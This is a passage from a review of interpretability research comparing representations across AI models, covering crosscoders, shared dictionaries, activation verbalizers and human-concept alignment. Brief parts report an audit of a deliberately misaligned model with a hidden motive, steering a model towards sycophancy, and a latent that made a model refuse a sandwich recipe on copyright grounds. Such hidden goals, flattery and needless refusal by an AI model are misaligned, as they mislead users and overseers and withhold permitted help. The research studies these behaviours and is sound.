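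The exclusive latents also affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues added groups of latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how much the output differed from the chat model's own. They took the 3,176 latents most specific to the chat model under the BatchTopK rule and split them in half by relative norm. Early in a response, adding the more exclusive half removed 50% of the difference, while adding the other half removed 6%. With the older penalty, the half ranked as less exclusive did slightly better.

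Even so, a crosscoder can't show whether fine-tuning created a feature or changed which inputs activate an existing one. Either would appear as a latent specific to the chat model.

### Models that did not grow from the same base

A base model and its fine-tuned version start with the same axes. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) instead compared two small language models that they had trained separately. One was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, and the other was a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Both had five layers and learned from the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories.

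A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared, but their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the training objective overestimates sharing when models differ a lot. The bias towards shared latents makes this conclusion likely, but the cosine similarities don't support it, because separately trained models have different axes. If toy model B were turned by 90 degrees instead of 45, its cat direction would have a cosine similarity of zero with A's, but both models would still encode cats.

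Chaudhari and colleagues' final crosscoder, which forced some latents to be shared, had 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture of experts. These counts depend on generous cut-offs. A latent counted as specific to one model if its direction in the other was less than 60% as long, so many "specific" latents may be features that both models encode at different strengths. The latents did not form the three separate clusters that appear with base and fine-tuned models, so any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Chaudhari and colleagues did not examine what the latents respond to.

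### Reserving room for differences

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addresses the bias by changing the crosscoder's design. Its dedicated feature crosscoder divides the latents into three groups before training. One group reads and reconstructs only model A's activations, another does the same for model B, and the third serves both models. Exclusive latents therefore no longer compete with shared ones for slots, and a latent in A's group has a direction of exactly zero in B.

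The first test of the dedicated crosscoder used artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 51 of them exclusive to model A and 51 to model B. Model B's activations were also randomly transformed to imitate a different architecture. The dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard one, particularly when the dictionary had fewer slots than there were concepts. Every design tested learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, which confirms the bias, but the delay was shorter with dedicated groups.

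The trade-off was usually more false positives. Some latents in the exclusive groups matched shared concepts, and others matched nothing. This is hard to avoid, because the researchers choose the size of each group in advance and training will fill the slots with something. The number of exclusive latents therefore doesn't show how many exclusive features exist. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the trade-off because they want to find dangerous differences between models, where missing one is worse than checking too many.

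They mainly compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 131,072 latents and reserving 5% of them for each model. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first lined up stretches of identical text. If one model encodes "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the researchers pair the first model's activation with the second's activation at "9".

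To test the shared part of the dictionary, they used it to translate "persona vectors", which are directions that make a model behave in a certain way when added to its activations. They had found vectors in Llama for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour without using the crosscoder. For each vector, they picked the shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it, then averaged the same latents' Qwen directions, giving more weight to the closer matches. Adding the translated sycophancy vector to Qwen made it flatter the user much as Llama had. No single latent had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of the vectors, so the translation depended on many latents having corresponding meanings in the two models. This is more convincing than a count of shared latents, because the crosscoder was not trained to translate persona vectors.

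Qwen's exclusive group contained a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen refused by default to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the latent made Qwen produce propaganda, and suppressing it led to a more truthful answer. The group also contained narrower latents for Taiwan, Hong Kong and the claim that Chinese lending creates "debt traps". Llama's exclusive group contained a latent for American exceptionalism. Across 30 prompts for each, steering the Communist Party and American exceptionalism latents strongly affected the model each came from and had almost no effect on the other.

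The researchers also tried to transfer latents between the two models without using the crosscoder. They trained a linear map between the models, used it to translate a latent's direction, steered both models and had Claude 4.1 Opus rate how similar the resulting behaviour was. All the political latents got the highest possible exclusivity score. Latents from the dedicated groups generally scored higher than the most exclusive-looking latents of a standard crosscoder.

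In a second comparison, the researchers paired GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They unexpectedly found a latent in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They found the Communist Party latent again in the DeepSeek model, but that model is built on Qwen3, so this is not an independent replication.

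Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The Communist Party latent appeared in all three training runs, which used different seeds, but the American exceptionalism latent and the narrower Chinese ones each appeared in two. "Exclusive" refers only to how a model represents something. Llama can discuss the Communist Party's positions well, but it has no single direction that does what Qwen's does. A vocabulary for both models would need entries that apply to only one of them.

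### Making every model use the same latents

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) takes the opposite approach and forces the models to use the same latents. In a universal autoencoder, two models may activate different latents for the same picture. SPARC adds up each latent's scores across all the models and selects the k latents with the highest totals for every model to use. Each model still has its own scores for those latents. A second loss term trains each model's code to reconstruct the other models' activations.

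They trained it on DINOv2 and on CLIP's image and text encoders. To check whether a latent means the same thing in two of these, they took the 50 test images that scored highest on it in each and counted the human labels on those images. Agreement is the sum of the smaller count for each label divided by the sum of the larger counts. If the top images show 40 cats and 10 dogs for DINOv2 but 30 cats and 20 dogs for CLIP, agreement is (30 + 10)/(40 + 20), or 0.67.

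| Method | Latents selected | Must rebuild other models | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | Jointly | Yes | 0.80 |
| Variant | Jointly | No | 0.73 |
| Variant | Separately | Yes | 0.26 |
| Variant | Separately | No | 0.17 |
| Universal autoencoder | Separately | Yes | 0.22 |

Joint selection alone accounts for most of the rise from 0.22 to 0.80, and it builds in much of the agreement. Suppose a latent scores 5 for DINOv2, 4 for CLIP's image encoder and 0.1 for CLIP's text encoder on pictures of buses. The total is high enough to select the latent, so it also counts as active for text. It can't be active for text on any picture where the total is too low. The text encoder's top 50 images will therefore mostly show buses, even if the text encoder barely represents buses in that latent.

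The same problem affects SPARC's reconstruction scores. Its average R² from one model to another was 0.51, compared with 0.29 for a universal autoencoder on the same data. But in SPARC the target model's activations help determine which latents are active, so the code already contains information about the activation being rebuilt, an advantage the universal autoencoder didn't have. The universal autoencoder also did surprisingly badly in this test. Its R² was only 0.11 when rebuilding DINOv2 from DINOv2's own code, although DINOv2 had been the easiest model to rebuild in the original experiment.

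Joint selection has a smaller advantage in a more practical test. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used the latents to locate objects in photographs given to DINOv2, by finding the regions that match CLIP's text encoding of an object's name. The average overlap with the objects' true outlines was 0.143 with joint selection and 0.129 with separate selection. CLIP's own image and text encoders scored 0.157 without any dictionary. DINOv2 never learned from text, so locating objects by name is a real achievement for a shared dictionary, but joint selection contributed far less to it than one would expect from the agreement scores.

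Alignment also made reconstruction less accurate for both CLIP encoders. R² was 0.66 for images and 0.73 for text when latents were selected jointly, compared with 0.73 and 0.87 when they were selected separately for each encoder. Individual latents also predicted the images' labels slightly less well when they were shared with the other models.

### One shared dictionary plus private ones

All these methods keep a separate direction for each model. In November 2026, Zhu and Luo proposed a single dictionary whose directions are literally the same for all models, with a private dictionary for each model to cover what is left over. A fixed random projection first converts every model's activations to 768 numbers, and one encoder then serves all the models:

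rebuilt aᵢ = (g × z)D + ((1 − g) × z)Dᵢ

D is the shared dictionary and Dᵢ is model i's private one. For each latent, the gate g holds a learned number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the latent's score goes to each dictionary. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction, both with the two dictionaries together and with the shared one alone. It also rewards activating the same shared latents across models.

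For ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the average R² was 0.60 with the shared and private dictionaries together, 0.54 with the shared one alone and 0.11 with the private ones alone. Zhu and Luo compare the 0.54 with cross-model scores of 0.41 for SPARC and 0.20 for the universal autoencoder. These scores measure different things, because SPARC and the universal autoencoder rebuild one model's representations from another model's code, while the 0.54 comes from rebuilding each model's representations from its own code.

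The toy models also show a problem with the design. "A cat slept on the sofa" is (1, 0) in A and (0.71, 0.71) in B. If both models produce the same code and use the same dictionary, the rebuilt activations must be identical, so at least one must be wrong. The dictionary can rebuild both accurately only if the models activate different latents, or the same ones to different degrees, for the same sentence. Some other methods avoid this by aligning the models' activations before training the dictionary, but a random projection doesn't align them. There is therefore a tradeoff between accuracy and agreement. When Zhu and Luo gave the shared dictionary's accuracy more weight in the loss, pictures became harder to match across models, while giving agreement more weight made the rebuilt activations worse.

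Even with the balance Zhu and Luo chose, matching was weak in absolute terms. With four models and 5,000 pictures, the closest shared representation in another model belonged to the same picture 3% of the time and to a picture of the same class 6% of the time. Guessing would give 0.02% and 0.1%, so the models do have something in common in this space, but not enough to assume that a shared latent has a single meaning. When Zhu and Luo trained an extra linear layer for the task with three models, same-picture matches rose to 99%. A similar layer on the ordinary projected activations, without a dictionary, reached 96%.

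It is also unclear what happens to the shared part as more models are added. Adding SigLIP to ViT, DINOv2 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt lowered the shared dictionary's average R² from about 0.59 to 0.55. But the average for ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP without ConvNeXt was about 0.54, so the drop may have happened because SigLIP is harder to describe, not because there were more models.

Zhu and Luo also added CLIP's image encoder after training. They froze the encoder, the gate and the shared dictionary, and trained only a linear adapter for CLIP's activations and a new private dictionary. Within five passes through the data, the shared dictionary reached an R² of 0.48 to 0.50, close to its score for the original models. A new model can therefore join without retraining the shared part, but the latents may not keep their meanings, because an adapter trained to rebuild activations could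 use the latent for cats to help rebuild activations for cars. Checking this would require comparing which pictures activate each latent in CLIP and in the original models.

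## Can explanations made for one model be reused on another?

With a shared dictionary, researchers don't have to explain each model separately, but they usually have to train the dictionary on all the models together. It might take less work to explain one model thoroughly and then connect others to it. The explanation could be a labelled dictionary, a direction that stands for some behaviour, or a second language model that describes activations in words.

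### A labelled dictionary as an atlas

Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, start from a public sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. It has about 16,000 latents with automatically generated labels, such as "Chess-related terminology and figures". They call this labelled dictionary a Concept Atlas. To connect a new model, they run 500,000 texts through both models and record the highest value that each latent and each neuron reaches on each text, which avoids having to match tokens. They then find the matrix T that comes closest to satisfying:

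neuron values ≈ latent values × Tᵀ, with TTᵀ = I

Each row of T describes one neuron of the new model as a mixture of labelled latents. The condition on the right makes this an orthogonal Procrustes problem, in which T may rotate or reflect the new model's space but not stretch it. To find where the new model represents chess, we compare the chess latent with every row. The scores show which neurons are most relevant, and together they form a direction that should make the model write about chess when added to its activations. If toy model A had labels, this method would find the 45-degree rotation and attach "cats" to the correct diagonal in B.

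To test retrieval, Puri and colleagues took 454 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B whose meanings they had checked. For each neuron, they generated texts about its concept, found the atlas latents that those texts activated, and used T to search for the neuron. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.97. Ranking the right neuron first every time would give 1, and ranking it second every time would give 0.5. Ordinary linear regression scored 0.03, so the type of map matters a lot. The chance level was 0.015, which matches a search over 454 candidates, so the search seems to have covered only the checked neurons and not the thousands of others in each layer. Finding a concept in an unexplored layer would be harder.

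Another test gave weaker results. The researchers translated single atlas latents into the new model and checked whether the translated direction ranked the same texts highly. Average precision, roughly the share of correct texts near the top of the ranking, was 0.36–0.49 across GPT-2, Qwen, Ministral and Llama models, versus 0.046 by chance. An atlas label is therefore informative about the new model but imprecise, since a translated chess entry, for example, would also pick out many texts that the original latent ignores.

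Steering worked, though the measure is generous. Among outputs that weren't already about a concept, the researchers measured the share that became about it after steering, at whichever strength worked best. This share was 24% for GPT-2, 27–55% for single layers of Llama and 85% when they steered several Llama layers at once. Steering the same layers in random directions achieved 2%. The measure doesn't account for whether the text still makes sense. When Puri and colleagues steered a joke towards Reddit comments, Llama kept repeating that it didn't understand the joke.

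The atlas also has no entries for concepts that Gemma's autoencoder missed, so no one can use it to find those concepts in the new model, even if the model represents them clearly.

### Moving a direction through anchors

For some purposes a single direction is enough. In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) transferred directions between models for ten "behavioural axes", including refusal, toxicity and sentiment. The refusal direction, for example, runs from a model's average activation on 100 harmless requests to its average on 100 harmful ones.

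To compare these directions across models, they used anchors, the shared reference inputs from relative representations. Each model processes the same 300 prompts, and a direction v becomes a list of its similarities to the 300 resulting activations:

u = Âv

Each row of Â is one anchor's activation, with the average subtracted and the length scaled to 1. Averaging u over several models gives a common direction, c. A new model has its own anchor table, Â′, which converts c into a direction in that model's own space:

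v′ = Â′ᵀc

The result is a weighted sum of the new model's anchor activations. This step only approximately inverts the first, but those activations are all it needs from the new model.

Among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, directions for the same axis had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 once expressed through anchors. Gemma 2's directions had an average similarity of only 0.19 to those of the other four. Kim and Han also trained a classifier on all but one of the models and used it to identify which of the ten axes a prompt belonged to from the remaining model's activations. It was right 83% of the time for the first four models but only 16% for Gemma. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

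Steering with the reconstructed refusal direction also changed how often Mistral refused. From the most negative to the most positive steering strength, its refusal rate rose by 22 percentage points on prompts like those used to find the direction, and by 43 and 46 points on two other sets of prompts. Steering with the maths direction made answers look more structured but didn't make them more accurate.

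Kim and Han's method relied on labelled examples from the new model, although they present it as needing none. They chose each model's layer by how well its directions agreed with those of the other families, and finding those directions takes labelled examples. Choosing layers this way probably helped only slightly, since similarity was stable across a broad range of middle layers.

### Descriptions in words

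Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid fixed labels altogether. Their natural-language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two further copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word's embedding and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation:

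text = verbalizer(h)

loss = ‖h − reconstructor(text)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. Without initial training, the verbalizer would produce nonsense, because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Both copies therefore train first on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. After this initial training, the NLA explains 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raises this to 60–80%.

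Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this loss does not explicitly reward a description for being readable or true. The two copies could even develop a private code, but there was little sign of one, since paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse.

False statements were a bigger problem. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the text never mentioned. It was more accurate about general themes than about names and quotations, and true statements were more likely than false ones to recur in descriptions of neighbouring tokens. But the rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for their themes and being sceptical of individual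 claims. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers can easily catch invented details about the input by checking the text, but the same kind of error could affect statements about a model's reasoning, which are harder to verify.

Some causal evidence suggests that the descriptions capture what a model is doing. While Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. At a high enough strength, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended on "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd.

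NLAs have also helped in a test by Anthropic, where an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools. However, training an NLA involves reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model, and the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. Using one verbalizer for several models is therefore attractive.

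### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A verbalizer is itself a language model and has learned its own facts about the world. Given an activation for "Paris", it might output "the capital of France" whether or not the model under study has learned that fact.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in two earlier methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt without any training, while latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains a language model to answer questions about activations. On a common test, with questions such as which currency a country uses, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% with LIT and also 64% when it saw only the original text and no activations. High scores on this test therefore can't show that a method reveals anything beyond the input.

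Li and colleagues then taught a model facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods, which also had invented names. The model learned the facts, but neither method could recover any of them from its activations. When they reversed the situation, so that the verbalizer knew the facts and the model under study didn't, 12–50% of the answers were right. Some may have been lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers, but none of this knowledge can have come from the model under study.

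NLAs learn by reconstruction instead of question answering, so these results may not fully apply to them. But NLAs carry the same risk, and it could be greater when the verbalizer and the model under study come from different families. Li and colleagues also used LIT to train Ministral to read Llama's activations. Ministral scored at most 20% on any category of question, while Llama scored 41–84% when reading its own activations.

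In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had more success across families by placing an adapter between the two models. The adapter is a small network that turns an activation into a series of vectors, which the describing model (the decoder) reads as if they were words. Zhao and colleagues first freeze the decoder and train the adapter to help it reproduce the text that led to the activation. They then train the adapter and a small set of added weights in the decoder on about 950,000 questions and answers about short texts. For another model, they can keep the decoder and its added weights fixed and train only a new adapter, although they still need a separate one for each layer.

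BERTScore measured how close the answers were in meaning to reference answers. With Llama 3.1 8B as the model under study, the score was 0.379 when Llama described itself and 0.369 when the smaller Qwen3-4B described it. Reusing a Qwen decoder trained on Qwen's own activations, and training only the adapter, gave a score of 0.346. The same decoder, with further training for each model, also worked for Gemma and Yi models of up to 34 billion parameters. So one describing model can serve several families with only a moderate loss, although none of these scores is high.

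Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The original decoder did badly without activations, and randomly initialised adapters didn't help. The trained adapter alone helped a little. With its extra weights but no activations, the decoder became much better at classification questions, such as sentiment or topic, because it had learned what the answers usually look like. It remained much weaker on specific facts and summaries, for which it needed the adapter. A correct description of a text's topic or tone is therefore weak evidence that the decoder learned anything from the activation.

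Details were unreliable even with the full system. When Qwen3-4B answered factual questions about its own activations, which should be the easier case, two language models judged 64–70% of the answers at least partly right about the topic, but only 24–30% at least partly right about the details. For example, one text reported that Syria had withdrawn security forces from parts of Lebanon, but the description was of Lebanese forces moving into a refugee camp to keep out Palestinians.

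### One connection for many tools

Zhao and colleagues' adapters serve only one purpose. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, tried to make each model work with many tools through a single pair of adapters. The pair consists of an encoder and a decoder, which connect the model to a shared 3,072-dimensional space called the Universal Activation Bus.

Because the models have different tokenizers, Kim and colleagues cut texts only where every source model has a token boundary, so that all of them read the same prefix. They then took each model's activation for the last token at the layer halfway through the network.

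The next step, N, puts the activations on a common scale. It subtracts each neuron's average, divides by its standard deviation and applies a whitening matrix, which reduces the correlations between neurons. In the toy model with the tripled car signal, this would bring the signal back to the same scale as the one for cats. The encoder and decoder for model m are then:

code: z = Φ_in(A_m N_m(h))

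rebuilt activation: ĥ = N_m⁻¹(B_m Φ_out(z))

Each model m has its own linear adapters, A_m and B_m. All the models share two small networks, Φ_in and Φ_out, and N_m⁻¹ reverses the scaling. Any encoder works with any decoder, so five models need five pairs of adapters instead of 20 separate maps.

Kim and colleagues trained the system with three losses:

loss = self-reconstruction + cross-reconstruction + 0.1 × contrastive loss

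Self-reconstruction measures how well a model's code rebuilds that model's own activation, and cross-reconstruction measures how well it rebuilds the other models' activations for the same text. The contrastive loss rewards a code for being closer to another model's code for the same text than to that model's codes for the other texts in a batch of 4,096. Reconstruction alone wouldn't guarantee this, because the decoders could rebuild the activations even if the models' codes for the same text differed.

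When a new model joins, everything already trained stays frozen. The researchers train only the new model's adapters, with the loss:

self-reconstruction + ‖z_new − average code of the source models‖²

Existing entries can't change meaning when a model is added this way, which meets the fourth requirement for a universal vocabulary. The source models were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B, and the main model added was OLMo-2-7B. OLMo's codes could be matched with the other models' codes for the same text, from among 3,600 candidates, at least 99.6% of the time. Training on 10,000 prefixes worked almost as well as training on 100,000.

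A code can identify a text almost perfectly and still lose much of the activation. The codes explained about 98–99% of the variance in the source models' own scaled activations but only 73% of it in OLMo's. One likely reason is that OLMo's layer has 4,096 neurons, which is more than the number of dimensions in the shared space. Kim and colleagues also added ten models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters, all from the same families as the source models. For the largest, Qwen3-14B, the codes explained 59% of the variance. It is unknown whether the method would work for the much larger models that companies now deploy.

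### Which models can join?

Kim and colleagues screened the models before training. They fitted a linear map between each candidate and Llama, then kept the candidates that matched more than half of 4,096 new texts correctly. Every candidate scored either at least 90% or at most 5%. Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2, Falcon3 and OLMo passed with scores of about 99%, while Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B failed. So the bus has worked only for models that a linear map could already match with Llama.

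The failures don't necessarily mean that those models represent different things. Kim and Han found that Mistral's behavioural directions agreed closely with Llama's, Zhao and colleagues could describe Gemma-3-4B's activations almost as well as Llama's, and Puri and colleagues built their atlas from a Gemma model. A split this sharp looks to me like something a technical obstacle would produce, such as a few extreme activations spoiling the map.

 
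Kim and colleagues do not identify the cause.

### Borrowed probes, latents and descriptions

They then tested three kinds of tool on the models that had passed. None of the tools received any training on OLMo.

| Tool and measure | Source models | OLMo | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared probes, average AUROC | 0.966 | 0.959 | 0.963 for probes made separately for each source model |
| Shared dictionary, overlap of active latents (Jaccard) | 0.59–0.61 | 0.60–0.61 | About 0.001 by chance |
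| Borrowed NLA, descriptions classified correctly | 88.2–94.4% | 84.9% | 95.3% for the NLA's own model |

The probes are linear classifiers for nine axes, most of them also in Kim and Han's study. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. An AUROC of 0.959 on a model the probes were not trained on is impressive, but some of the axes were easy. For toxicity, the positive examples were toxic online comments and the negative examples were news articles, so a probe could score well just by detecting news. For sentiment and emotion, where the positive and negative examples came from the same collection, scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. The "refusal" probe detects whether a request is harmful, not whether the model will refuse it.

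The shared dictionary has 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active at a time. It was trained on codes that the bus had already aligned, whereas universal sparse autoencoders are trained on the models' own activations. The Jaccard score divides the number of latents active in both models by the number active in at least one. If 24 of the 32 coincide, the score is 24/(32 + 32 − 24), or 0.60. So two models typically share about three-quarters of their active latents for the same text.

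Agreement on individual latents is similar. For 590 latents, Kim and colleagues compared the texts that activated each one most strongly in different models, and the median overlap was 0.57. Their example latents, one for cardinal numbers and one for nationalities, both scored above 0.8, but they picked these from a group with high overlap, so a typical entry in the dictionary has a less consistent meaning.

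The shared dictionary also loses more information than separate ones. Kim and colleagues replaced each model's activation with the version rebuilt from the dictionary and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. They report that the shared dictionary kept 94–99% of the usefulness of a separate dictionary, but 0% on this scale means replacing the activation with zeros, which is very easy to beat. The increase in prediction error was two to six times as large with the shared dictionary as with a separate one.

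For the third tool, they connected Qwen2.5-7B, which already had a trained NLA, and decoded the other models' codes into Qwen activations, which the NLA then described. A simple text classifier, trained on descriptions of Qwen's own activations, assigned each new description to one of the nine axes. OLMo's lower score came mostly from sentiment, where the classifier labelled only 6% of the examples correctly. The shared probe could detect sentiment in OLMo's codes, so the information was probably lost in the translation to Qwen or in the description.

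This test measures only broad categories. The same kind of classifier, trained and tested on the original texts, was right just 79.6% of the time, probably because the NLA describes similar texts in similar phrases. The finer details varied between models. For one medical text, the description of Qwen's own activation mentioned cancer and prevention trials. The descriptions for the other models mentioned ageing and patient anecdotes (Llama), prostate-cancer imaging (SmolLM2), and a debate about cancer and diet (OLMo). All four are about cancer research, but someone who relied on the details would get four different accounts of the text.

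### Does the description still belong to the original model?

The bus creates some of the agreement that these tests measure. Its contrastive loss directly rewards matching texts across models, so near-perfect matching shows that the models' codes can be aligned, but not that they were already the same. Training a new model also pulls its codes towards the average of the source models. This discourages encoding whatever is peculiar to the new model, although self-reconstruction has the opposite effect. If the pull succeeded completely, Qwen's NLA would describe what the source models usually encode for a text, which would be little help to someone trying to find out why OLMo in particular gave a strange answer.

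Another experiment by Kim and colleagues makes this worry more concrete. They translated one model's activation for the last token of a text into another model's space, then used the second model's upper layers to predict the next token. The prediction matched the second model's usual one 72–88% of the time, while the two unmodified models agreed only 59–67% of the time. Agreement with the first model hardly changed. When they translated Llama's activation into Qwen's space, the combined model introduced itself as Qwen.

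The translated activations were clearly usable, unlike those in the Pythia stitching experiment, where accuracy fell almost to zero. But the second model kept everything it had computed for the earlier tokens, which made the task easier. The results are also consistent with the translation mostly supplying what the second model would have computed itself.

A better test could use invented people, as Li and colleagues did. Researchers could teach OLMo facts about them that Qwen2.5-7B doesn't know, then check whether the borrowed NLA's explanations include those facts. If the explanations reflected only how Qwen would interpret the same text, they would omit the facts, even if they identified the topic well.

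## Do the shared features match human concepts?

Every tool for reusing explanations produces a label or description for people to read, which will be accurate only if the model's concepts are reasonably close to human ones. Researchers have studied both whether a model agrees with people, for example about which animals are alike, and whether the features that models share with one another are also the ones they share with people. These questions differ because a single model could agree with people for reasons peculiar to its training, and other models might not share the features behind that agreement.

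### The natural abstraction hypothesis

*Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives a general reason to expect models and people to learn the same concepts. Little of what happens inside a thing affects anything far away. A car contains a huge number of atoms, but it affects a pedestrian at the far end of the street through only a few quantities, such as its position, speed and size. Anything that has to predict what happens on the street, whether a person, a crow or a neural network, can track those quantities and ignore the rest. According to the post, such short summaries exist for most systems, they are the concepts people ordinarily use, and a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones.

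In the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth adds that something like this must be true quite often for science to work as it does. Astronomers could hardly predict a planet's path if they had to know where all its rocks were. The project's ultimate goal is an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that finds the abstractions in an environment and represents them in a standard format. This would be a large step towards a universal vocabulary, because the entries would come from the world rather than from any particular model.

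The argument is more convincing about the existence of useful summaries than about their uniqueness. A mechanic listening to the engine needs a different summary of the car from the pedestrian's, so two minds with different purposes might divide up the same world differently. A commenter under the post draws this distinction and points to science itself, where competing schools describe the same phenomenon in different terms. (The commenter is still optimistic, because an AI might learn so many useful abstractions that the human ones are among them.)

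The hypothesis is also hard to test with current models, because they learn from photographs and text that people made. The theory is unfinished too. *Natural Abstractions*, a summary, distinguishes the hypothesis from Wentworth's mathematical description of it, and criticises the project's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* page estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time people work on the subject.

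### Which is the odd one out?

Psychologists use the odd-one-out task to study how people organise objects. A participant sees photographs of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people given a tomato, milk and a table will probably pick the table, because the others are food. If wine replaces the table, they may pick the tomato, because milk and wine are both drinks. The third object supplies a context for comparing the other two, so a large number of triplets covers many of the ways two things can be alike.

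Researchers then look for a small set of dimensions that predicts the choices. Each object gets a number, never negative, on each dimension:

| Object | Food | Drink | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wine | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The inner product of two rows measures how similar the objects are. Tomato and milk score 1, and neither has anything in common with table, so table is the odd one out. Among tomato, milk and wine, the odd one out is tomato, because milk and wine score 2, more than tomato scores with either.

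The largest collection of human choices, THINGS, has 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). That is less than 0.5% of the billion or so possible triplets, so the dimensions have to predict the rest. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions behind human judgements. Many have obvious names, such as "animal-related" and "red", but others are awkward to put into words, such as "decay-related or grainy" and "oriented or many things".

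Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the same task to language models and to multimodal models, which also accept images. They collected 4.7 million judgements about the same 1,854 objects and again derived 66 dimensions. These dimensions were interpretable and grouped objects much as the human ones do, though not identically. They also aligned with activity in brain regions that respond to bodies, places and faces. Xinhua (2025) reported that multimodal models matched people's choices better than text-only ones.

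This is good evidence that models can answer as people do, but the dimensions describe the models' answers, not their activations. A model trained on enough text to learn that people group milk with wine could give the human answer even if its activations for the two are arranged quite differently.

Studies that examine representations more directly have found larger differences. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) derived the same kind of dimensions for people and for an image network. The network's dimensions reflected visual properties far more than meaning, and some that seemed to fit a human label didn't match the human dimension with that label. Text-only models have the opposite weakness. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared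 models with human ratings of about 4,442 words and found that the models did poorly on features related to the senses and movement.

### Categories and their typical members

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used data from three classic 1970s studies in which people rated how typical 1,049 items were of 34 categories. A robin, for example, is a very typical bird. For each of more than 40 language models, with 300 million to 72 billion parameters, the researchers sorted the model's representations of the items into as many clusters as there were human categories.

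The clusters matched the categories fairly well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models' best layers reached about 0.55. Model size mattered little. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as high as or higher than models a hundred times larger.

Agreement within categories was much weaker. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item was to the name of its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this with human ratings of how typical the item was. Most of the correlations were below 0.2, though BERT's was 0.38. The test assumes that models represent typicality as closeness to the category's name, but they could represent it in some other way. The researchers couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because they needed access to the representations.

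Their most quoted conclusion is that models compress aggressively while people keep finer distinctions. It rests on a score for any way of grouping the items, where lower is better:

score = complexity + distortion

Complexity is how many bits an item's group gives about which item it is. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. The toy model P places cat, dog, horse, car, bus and train at 0, 1, 3, 10, 12 and 15. Separating animals from vehicles gives a complexity of 1 and a distortion of 2.9, so the score, which is their sum, is 3.9. A person might prefer to group together things that people ride, which puts the horse with the vehicles. Complexity then falls slightly to 0.9, but distortion rises to 13.1, so the score is 14.0.

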